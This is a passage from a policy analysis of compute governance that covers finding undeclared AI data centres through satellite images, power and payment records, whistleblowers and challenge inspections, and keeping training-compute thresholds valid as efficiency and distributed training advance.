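The August image contradicts Khazna's statement if "steel structures" meant the building's frame, though the study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different. Such images are useful for checking declarations, because an operator might report that a building is unfinished when it is already running, or claim more capacity than it has.

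The Ajman images are less encouraging for a search. Those from May 2024, five months before the announcement, show two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. An analyst who did not know Khazna's plans would have had no reason to suspect a data centre.

The second site was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI had 200,000 GPUs. The author identified three substations in a satellite image from October 2025. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them. The third was about the same size as the larger one, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This agreed with the utility's statement that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts. Epoch AI estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment at 200 to 500 megawatts. That range includes the published figure of 300 but is too wide to reveal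 a hidden cluster of moderate size.

According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at the site, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 in spring 2025. After public complaints, xAI started to dismantle the extra ones. It received approval for 15 permanent turbines by July, and 12 were visible in October. However, a monitor looking for an undeclared site would not know where to send an aircraft, as local people did here.

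### What Epoch AI's tracker covers

Epoch AI's tracker is the largest public attempt to find AI data centres. It covered 13 large American sites when it began in November 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

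The other 54 per cent is not all hidden, because the tracker concentrates on the largest data centres and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 megawatts, which are easier to miss, could add up to a significant amount of compute.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. If it has only a rough location, it searches satellite images of the area. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers found a large area of cleared land there and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio, they accidentally found one belonging to Amazon and another belonging to Microsoft.

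To estimate a site's power, they count the cooling units and work out each unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, and peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's maximum power divided by the computers' maximum power. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. For a Google building in Nebraska, an estimate based on its seven cooling towers came to 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

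Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. Researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much analysts can learn without visiting. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI judged that one building was running by June 2025 because moving fans had left coloured smears in a satellite image. In March 2026, vapour above the cooling towers suggested that it was still running, while a crane stood over a second building. By May the second building had spinning fans and cars parked outside, and by August a third was running too. Epoch AI estimated that the site then had 170 megawatts of IT power.

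Turning that power into a number of chips is harder because the images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, based on the Huawei chips it believes the site uses. An analyst who wrongly assumed the site used H100s, which need about 130 megawatts per 100,000, would estimate roughly 130,000.

Epoch AI's tracker is strong evidence that outsiders can follow large data centres whose owners aren't trying to hide them. Even Horinger began with an official ceremony. The tracker provides much less evidence about projects whose owners publish nothing, so its coverage figure should not be used as the probability of detecting one.

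### How much compute fits below a power threshold

A monitor with access to electricity records can look for unexplained demand, but it needs a threshold to keep the number of sites manageable. With a threshold of 10 megawatts and the estimate of 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, an undeclared site could hold

10 / 130 × 100,000 ≈ 7,700 H100s

without appearing on the list. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. If computing per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, the same threshold would miss 7,700 × 1.6^3, or about 31,500 H100e, after three years. They could complete the same run in about three months.

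Newer figures exist for both inputs. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute exceeded 15 million H100e and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is roughly 67 megawatts per 100,000 H100e, about half the older figure, because the world's stock now includes more efficient chips than the H100.

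The newer figure for annual growth in performance per watt is lower, at about 1.33-fold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their power requirements every 13 months, which gives annual growth of 2^(12/9 − 12/13). The 1.6-fold figure is for chips, not whole supercomputers, so the two need not agree.

| Power per 100,000 H100e | Hidden below 10 MW at first | After three years at 1.33-fold | After three years at 1.6-fold |
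|---|---|---|---|
| 130 MW (H100s only) | 7,700 H100e | 18,000 H100e | 31,500 H100e |
| 67 MW (world average, January 2026) | 15,000 H100e | 35,000 H100e | 61,000 H100e |

The second row is the better starting point for a search today, unless the country has to rely on less efficient chips. At Horinger's ratio of about 210 megawatts per 100,000 H100e, a 10-megawatt site would hold only about 4,800 H100e. Export controls that keep the most efficient chips out of China could therefore make a hidden site there easier to find.

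Monthly electricity bills can make a site's capacity look smaller than it is, because they show only average power use. Epoch AI says that data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with a capacity of 12.5 to 17 megawatts could therefore average less than 10. Records of peak demand would reduce this problem.

Lowering the threshold brings in far more innocent sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100e draws about 1 megawatt, similar to ordinary commercial customers such as large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. *How to Catch a GPU* says that an outside observer cannot distinguish a data centre of that size from these customers by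 its power use.

Utility records also miss off-grid power, and a hostile state may refuse to share them. Even so, utility records and satellite images can each reveal sites that the other misses. Records may show that an ordinary-looking building uses a suspicious amount of electricity, while images may show the turbines at an off-grid site.

### Why most alarms will be false

Consider a search of 1,000 candidate sites, of which five are undeclared AI data centres. The screening method recognises 80 per cent of real ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It will produce about:

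- 5 × 0.80 = 4 true alarms
- 995 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false alarms

So only one in six flagged sites is an undeclared data centre, even though the method correctly rules out 98 per cent of other sites. Halving the false alarm rate would remove ten false alarms, while raising sensitivity to 100 per cent would add only one true alarm.

Screening more candidates also produces more false alarms. If the monitor lowered its power threshold and screened 20,000 sites with the same method, it would raise about 400 false alarms. The real data centres among the 20,000 would probably also be smaller and therefore harder to recognise.

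A second, independent check can reduce the list to a manageable length. If the monitor applies an equally accurate check to only the 24 flagged sites, it will confirm about 3.2 of the four real ones and wrongly confirm about 0.4 of the other 20. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining sites would be real. However, the two checks together find only 64 per cent of all real sites, because each misses one in five of those it examines.

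The monitor could instead investigate every site that either check flags. Running both checks on all 1,000 candidates would find 96 per cent of the real sites but raise about 39 false alarms. This might be better when the second stage is a search of public records that takes little effort. Requiring both checks to agree makes more sense before an inspection, which could cause a diplomatic dispute.

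These figures hold only if the checks are independent. Thermal images and power bills are not independent, because a cold-storage warehouse that uses a lot of electricity also gives off a lot of heat, so both checks could flag it. The second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as records of who paid for the building and what they bought to put in it.

### Checking permits, purchases and payments

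Building permits and environmental records often state what a site is for. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators cause pollution. Epoch AI uses these permits to find the number and capacity of the generators, which often indicate how much power the site will need. Applications may also include floor plans, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

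Such records can lower suspicion about a site as well as raise it. If they show that a flagged building is a cold store that has ordered refrigeration equipment, the monitor can move it down the list. A building described as a warehouse should move up if it has forty backup generators, a large new substation and no lorries. The same kind of mismatch drew inspectors' attention to the supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya.

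Permits are less useful where governments don't publish them, and a state could exempt a secret project from needing one. Even so, Epoch AI found a local government notice that a new building at Horinger had been completed. A central government that wants secrecy has to make every local office and contractor cooperate.

Payments are harder to avoid than permits, because somebody has to buy the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site costs about $300 million, around two-thirds of it for servers and networking. A site too small to be found by its power use may still leave records of large payments.

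The monitor needs to track more than chips, because a diverted chip may have false paperwork while the transformers and chillers for the same site have accurate invoices. Orders for all three going to related companies in one district would be much more suspicious than orders for any one of them. A chip registry helps if it already shows which chips are unaccounted for.

*AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining such records as banks do in anti-money-laundering (AML) work. It describes a tool that people in Ukraine built to search the government's procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity. The paper acknowledges that a full system would probably need many people and significant funding.

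A state can still hide a payment in a secret budget, and a large company can hide one among its lawful projects. If a cloud company spends $50 billion on data centres in a year, an extra $300 million adds only 0.6 per cent. Financial records are therefore most useful for detecting purchases by companies that have no ordinary reason to buy this much equipment.

### What insiders can reveal

Employees may know why someone built a data centre and whose model it is training, which a satellite cannot show. They may also know where the chips came from, whether managers gave inspectors false records, and whether there is a second site. People who arrange the project's power or buy its cooling equipment may have useful evidence even if they know nothing about AI.

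Baker and colleagues propose three ways to use this knowledge: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work by states. All three have precedents, and the first two need little new technology. Interviewers can look for inconsistencies between people's accounts. States can gather intelligence without the suspected country's permission, but other countries may find that intelligence hard to verify, especially if the state that gathered it won't reveal its sources.

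If 200 people know about a project and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it falls to 18 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the chances may not be independent, because a state could make all the staff less likely to report by choosing loyal people or threatening their families. An operator can also divide the work so that few people understand what the site is for.

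*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development or to the design and production of advanced chips. It suggests a monitor could confirm that they are not working on secret projects. A sudden move by a group of specialists to an unknown employer might be a useful lead. But tracking specialists would mean watching many people who have done nothing wrong, so a monitor would need strict limits on what data it collected and how long it kept the data.

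### Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers

An insider needs a safe way to contact the monitor and some reason to take the risk. In the United States, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer both to people who report illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in May 2026. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would:

- pay 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected as a result of a whistleblower's original information
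- require the Bureau of Industry and Security to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of the bill becoming law
- require a formal investigation of credible reports within 60 days, with updates to the whistleblower every 30 days
- guarantee confidentiality and forbid employers to dismiss or harass people who lawfully report violations

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act still needed the House's approval. Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson had introduced a House version in December 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*). In November 2026, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) listed three chip bills that the Senate had added to the annual defence bill, and the Act was not among them.

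If the government collected a $100 million fine, the whistleblower could receive $10 million to $30 million. That might persuade a salesperson or shipping agent to report how chips reached an undeclared site. It would do little to persuade a technician at a site that uses domestic chips, because there has been no illegal export. A reward that depends on fines also fails when the violator is a foreign government that will never pay them.

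The Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses, breaches of federal AI law, or a company's failure to deal with specific dangers to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

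An employee who reported an undeclared training run might not qualify under the second ground, because no federal law currently requires developers to report large runs. A reporting duty would strengthen whistleblower protection, even if no inspector could check the reports. California already protects some AI whistleblowers, and the EU's AI Office has a reporting tool.

None of these measures can stop a foreign government from imprisoning a witness. An international monitor would need to receive reports from abroad without exposing the sender, and probably to resettle witnesses and their families. It would also have to check each report, since a rival company or government could send false ones. A good test is whether the report contains details the monitor can compare with images or purchase records it already holds.

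### Asking for a challenge inspection

Once several independent sources point to the same place, the monitor can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site suspected of undeclared activity. No international agreement yet provides for such visits to AI data centres, so the rules for starting one still have to be written.

Under one workable procedure, a member state or the monitor's own analysts would request a visit by submitting evidence of suspicious activity at a specified location. If a small panel found that at least two independent kinds of evidence supported the request, it would authorise the visit and inform the host government, which would have no vote on whether it went ahead. Without the second kind of evidence, most visits in the example above would be to innocent sites.

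The notice period for an inspection should be shorter than the time an operator needs to remove the chips. In Iraq, guards kept inspectors out of a camp for three days, and the equipment disappeared. If a host delays entry, inspectors should at least be able to watch the exits and search vehicles that leave. During the delay, satellite operators can take new images, and the utility can preserve its power records.

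Inside, the inspectors would look for AI chips and compare any they found with the declared inventory. They could also interview staff and copy power and job records. A suspicious building may have no AI cluster, and it may hold legitimate secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a country may resist inspections of data centres that run classified government networks. The host could cover screens and remove documents, as long as inspectors could still see whether the racks held AI chips.

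A host might refuse inspectors entry altogether. Baker and colleagues suggest that other states could presume a refusal indicates a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make refusal itself a violation. The second rule is easier to apply because everyone can see whether inspectors were refused entry.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent hosts refuse. Take the 24 sites flagged by the first screening, of which four are real, and suppose that 90 per cent of violators would refuse an inspection. The result changes considerably with the behaviour of the 20 innocent hosts:

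| Innocent hosts who refuse | Expected refusals by violators | Expected refusals by innocent hosts | Chance that a refusing site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 3.6 | 4 | 47 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90 per cent |

A state with military secrets might well refuse an intrusive search even if it had no hidden AI chips. Limiting what inspectors can see would give it less reason to refuse, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. An agreement should set those limits in advance. Otherwise the state could argue that it refused the conditions of the visit and not the visit itself.

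### Can a state hide a large project?

Large projects are said to be hard to hide because many things would have to stay secret at once. Epoch AI estimates that a 130-megawatt site with 100,000 H100s would cost nearly $4 billion. It would need chips from a narrow supply chain and a long period of construction, and its workers would all have to keep it secret. Images taken during construction stay in commercial archives, so an analyst who receives a tip years later can still examine the foundations. The Federation of American Scientists says these images can also reveal the planned layout of the racks.

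Most of the evidence for this view comes from projects that were not secret, such as Colossus and Horinger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues the opposite about a state willing to spend billions of dollars on deception. It notes that about 500 data centres have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and that over 80 per cent of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. A state could put AI chips in an existing building whose power and cooling already look normal. The state might also have its own power supply. The US navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, which suggests that a major military power could supply a secret site without using the public grid.

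An undeclared data centre could also be underground. Intelligence agencies have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction, but these may not distinguish a data centre from a bunker. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal data centres hidden underwater. Teague notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train frontier models, and that nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect before this paper.

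The sceptics' argument is stronger for buildings, particularly existing ones on military land, than for whole projects. Hiding a building doesn't hide the purchase of its chips or stop its staff from talking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also says whistleblowers could expose secret data centres that other methods miss.

It also accepts that a search for data centres may work if only sites with more than 50,000 AI chips matter. A site with 50,000 H100s needs about 65 megawatts, which is within the range where the Federation of American Scientists expects distinctive features to be visible. At the world's average efficiency in January 2026, the same computing power (50,000 H100e) needs only about 34 megawatts, which is below that range. Developers could also divide the work among many small sites, each of which would be even harder to find.

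## Keeping thresholds valid as hardware and training methods change

As chips become more efficient, a search with a fixed power threshold misses more compute. Legal thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can fail in the same way because they use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relationship between the two keeps changing.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He says a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that a developer can train below the threshold is harmless. More efficient training makes both conditions harder to meet. Training across many small sites undermines the first, and methods that add capability without much more training compute undermine the second.

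### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less compute to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls r-fold each year, the time until a model needs only a tenth as much compute is

t = 1 / log10(r) years

The most cited estimate of r comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates: about 3-fold, from a study of openly released models, and about 4-fold, a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

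Newer estimates of algorithmic progress tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale. Their estimate of progress was higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) studied models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The required compute fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year in an average using the author's own weights. For the following year, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

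Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The table shows how long it would take, at some of these rates, for the compute a model needs to fall from 10^26 FLOP today to 10^25.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 years |
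| 6-fold | An illustrative middle rate | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year |
| 16-fold | MIRI's median line | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months |

At any of these rates, a model that falls under California's law today could drop below the law's 10^26 threshold within a few months, because even a small improvement would be enough. The table also shows how long it would take to drop below the EU's threshold.

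The estimates differ so much partly because the data are poor. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and they can tune models to do well on tests. Tests also soon become too easy to measure further progress. Epoch AI adds that some trend lines like MIRI's are based on only a handful of models. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found it reasonable to say that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated the underlying progress.

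The 60-fold figure is therefore a poor central estimate. But the data behind the 3-fold figure end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. A regulator could plan around the 10-fold figure and check whether its rules would still work at 60-fold.

Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which most language models now use. The gains were much smaller for small training runs, and might have been only 20-fold over the whole period at 10^16 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the study extrapolates from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger, so its figures for large models are uncertain. If the study is right, a threshold could stay valid for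 several years and then become outdated within months of a new design.

### Slowing the research instead

Efficiency gains also weaken rules that depend on the size of a cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. With efficiency tripling each year, a developer could train it with about 1,000 two years later. If a law required registration only above 5,000, the developer could legally use an unregistered cluster. The computing power a dollar buys also grows about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of reaching a given capability falls nearly 4-fold a year and more developers can afford it.

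*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitoring must either cover a large share of compute from the start or keep expanding. It also warns that AI systems may speed up these gains by automating the research behind them.

Barnett considers another response, restricting research that makes training more efficient. He thinks governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. Inspectors could enforce them by tracking and interviewing leading researchers, much as they might when searching for secret projects. He considers the effects of algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, which is a reason to act before a discovery is made.

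Barnett acknowledges that such restrictions may be hard to verify. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research. Tracking people would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Restricting research would also be disproportionate for a law like California's, which requires transparency and does not limit development, and revising the threshold is much simpler.

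### Why a fixed threshold also captures too many models

Bigger budgets push many more models over a threshold, even as better methods let some capable models stay under it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used Epoch AI's data on notable models to forecast how many released models will exceed fixed thresholds. They projected the world's total AI compute, estimated how much of it would go to training, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

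| Training compute | End of 2026, median (90 per cent interval) | End of 2028, median (90 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2027 figure is 10 in the cautious scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. The two forecasts broadly agree, but they draw on the same database, so neither strongly confirms the other. Both count only notable models, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

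Kumar and Manning tested an alternative threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, a threshold set at a tenth of that run's compute would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year, so a regulator could plan its staffing around that number.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run's compute lets efficiency gains move models below it faster. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 FLOP, so the threshold is 10^26. If frontier runs grow 4.5-fold in a year, the threshold rises to 4.5 × 10^26. If training also becomes 3 times as efficient, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the start of the year needs only 3.3 × 10^25 at the end. The threshold is then about 13.5 times the compute needed to train that model.

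A threshold that moves with the most advanced models suits a rule meant for those models, such as a duty to publish safety plans. A rule about a particular danger, such as a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient, so a single threshold can't serve both kinds of rule for long.

### Training across many sites

To train a model on many chips, developers often give each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the data, then regularly combine what the copies have learned into a common version. Doing this after every small step requires extremely fast links, so developers have usually put the chips in one building. Newer methods train each copy for longer between exchanges. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), this may reduce communication enough for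 training to run over ordinary internet connections.

A rule based on cluster size assumes that chips must be close together, or joined by very fast links, to work on one large model. If slow links are enough, several sites that are each below the threshold could together do the work of one large cluster. This has the same effect as compute structuring in the cloud, except that the developer may own the chips, in which case there is no cloud provider to report it.

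Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Distributed training is already normal commercial practice. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and limited power at individual sites will encourage others to do the same. Traffic between two data centres is therefore not suspicious in itself. Decentralised training is less advanced. Start-ups have trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, but these performed worse than other models of similar size. If the method improves, there may be no single developer that a regulator can ask to report a run or stop it.

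Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled distributed training and found that sites that each fall below every proposed registration limit could together exceed the compute thresholds in current law. The model extrapolates far beyond any published test, which is its main uncertainty. Its central efficiency figures come from experiments that used at most 16 copies of a model, each with at most 16 billion parameters. The largest published run of this type used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU threshold. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain.

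A training run spread over many sites needs at least as many chips as one at a single site. Rahman expects it to need more, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges of updates, which wastes some of the computation. Chip registries therefore remain useful even when searching for large buildings does not. For the same reason, Kryś and colleagues think export controls on chips will still matter.

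### Limiting memory as well as speed

MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That limit is about 6,000 times lower than the one in the US executive order that President Trump revoked. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. Training across small, unregistered sites would therefore be illegal, but a monitor might not notice it.

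MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change intended to make illicit distributed training easier to notice. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have that amount.

The first version of the limit covered only speed, so a site using chips with a lot of memory for their speed could stay under the limit and still have enough memory to train a large model. With the added memory limit, an evader has to either train a smaller model, which uses the compute less efficiently, or split each copy of the model between sites, which creates more traffic and more errors. MIRI estimates that the evader would need about five times as many sites either way.

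That estimate comes from the simulator Rahman used, so it has the same uncertainty about scale. Still, having five times as many sites to find would help the monitor considerably. If each site independently has a 1 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the calculation used for whistleblowers gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 100 sites, and a 99 per cent chance with 500. More sites also need more deliveries, power connections and technicians, any of which could lead to a discovery.

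Under the memory limit, each site would hold fewer chips, so it would use less power and need fewer staff. If this also makes the sites harder to find, the benefit is smaller. The table shows how much smaller it could be.

| Yearly chance of discovering each site | 100 sites | 500 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 39 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | 18 per cent | 63 per cent |
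| 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |

If the chance of detecting each site fell from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, 500 small sites would be about as hard to detect as 100 larger ones, and the memory limit would not have made detection more likely. A fall that large seems unlikely, because many of the ways to discover a site, such as a technician talking about it, don't depend much on its size. However, the chances may not be independent, because a government could protect all its sites from the same inspectors.

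To expose the whole operation, inspectors who find one site also need evidence linking it to the others. A cluster below the limit is legal, so its owner can claim to be using it for something harmless. If inspectors recognised only one in ten of the sites they found as part of a larger run, each site's chance of exposing the operation would fall from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and even 500 sites would give only a 39 per cent chance of exposure. MIRI expects inspections to find such links at least some of the time. One link could then lead to many more sites, which the calculation does not take into account.

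Rahman has also rated several countermeasures, based on his own judgement rather than tests. He considers a chip registry with location verification highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states, and the memory limit moderately effective against both. He rates internet traffic monitoring as very weak, so a regulator should not rely on internet providers to make up for a missing registry.

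### How long a limit of 16 H100s would last

Even a limit this low will not last indefinitely. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Training would have to become about 500 times more efficient before a developer could use them to train, within a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today. That would take 5.7 years if efficiency rose 3-fold each year, 2.7 years if it rose 10-fold and 1.5 years if it rose 60-fold. It may take longer if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, small runs benefit less from new methods. Barnett points out that monitoring compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

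The burden on ordinary buyers will also grow as chips improve. Rahman says the memory limit would exempt research workstations and standard eight-H100 servers, which have 640 gigabytes in total. The Blackwell chips in Nvidia's 72-chip rack have 192 gigabytes each, so seven of them exceed the limit. Those seven chips do about as much work as 16 H100s, so the rule should cover them. But a university that buys one eight-chip server of this generation would have to register it, and the regulator would have many more owners to deal with.

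### Changes that a training threshold does not capture

Some new training methods change which kinds of computing matter. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Much of the computing goes into producing answers, which needs little communication between sites, so checks built to recognise pre-training traffic may miss it.

Developers can also use more compute after training. A "reasoning" model gives better answers when it works on a question for longer, so two models with the same training FLOP can differ greatly in capability. Kumar and Manning assume that the share of AI compute used to train released models will fall from 40 per cent in 2026 to 30 per cent in 2027. A training threshold would then apply to a smaller share of AI compute.

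Barnett says governments may have to monitor how developers run models if the extra computing used at that stage makes the models dangerous. If this takes a great deal of computing, only large clusters could do it, and those would already be monitored. Monitoring would have to cover much smaller machines if a little computing is enough. A model that needs 10,000 or more chips to train may run on only a few.

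Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can put a capable model below a compute threshold. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. If the same ratio applied to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the copy would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. The ratio may be quite different for today's much larger models. Even so, a regulator should ask developers which other models produced their training data, because the copy's compute total alone would not show where its abilities came from.

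The EU's wording helps with at least some of these cases. The Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces, refer to the "cumulative" compute used for training. On a plain reading, this includes reinforcement learning after pre-training but not the compute later used to answer users' questions.

New chip designs can make operation counts misleading. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so an auditor who assumes a cluster is doing 16-bit work could underestimate its capacity by half. MIRI's registration limit avoids this by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits, which gives the same result in both cases. Thresholds set only in FLOP lack this correction, so declarations should state which number format each job used.

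### What to track and when to revise

Reviewers can't tell whether a threshold still works unless its purpose is stated. The law or agreement should name the capability of concern and the tests that show whether a model has it. Some of the tests should be secret, so that developers can't train models to pass or fail them. Reviewers can then track a few measurements, each with a trigger level agreed in advance. The trigger levels below are suggestions for a first version.

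| What to track | Trigger for a revision | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| The least compute with which any model has reached the capability of concern | It falls below three times the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| The largest published training run over ordinary internet links | It exceeds a tenth of the threshold | Lower the registration limit for clusters |
| The number of models above the threshold | The regulator can't examine them all | Reduce the duties for less capable models, or hire more staff |
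| The speed and memory of a common server | One server exceeds the registration limit | Simplify registration for single servers |
| Gains in capability without more pre-training | A model below the threshold passes the tests | Designate that model, then revise the rule |

The EU threshold has not yet met the second trigger, because the largest run Rahman cites reached about a twentieth of the threshold. That figure counts FLOP, so three more efficiency doublings in the same hardware would not change it. This row therefore has to be read with the first.

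Public data are not precise enough for the first row. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, it identified 33 and found another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. For some models, it had to estimate the compute from test scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average and that it could not use for reasoning models. A regulator therefore needs figures from developers, with checks like those described earlier for declared data centres.

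### Allowing for slow decisions

A threshold continues to lose force while officials are deciding whether to change it. If L is the number of years until the next revision can take effect, the threshold should be

threshold = compute needed today / r^L

For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Next revision in 18 months | Next revision in 3 months |
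|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

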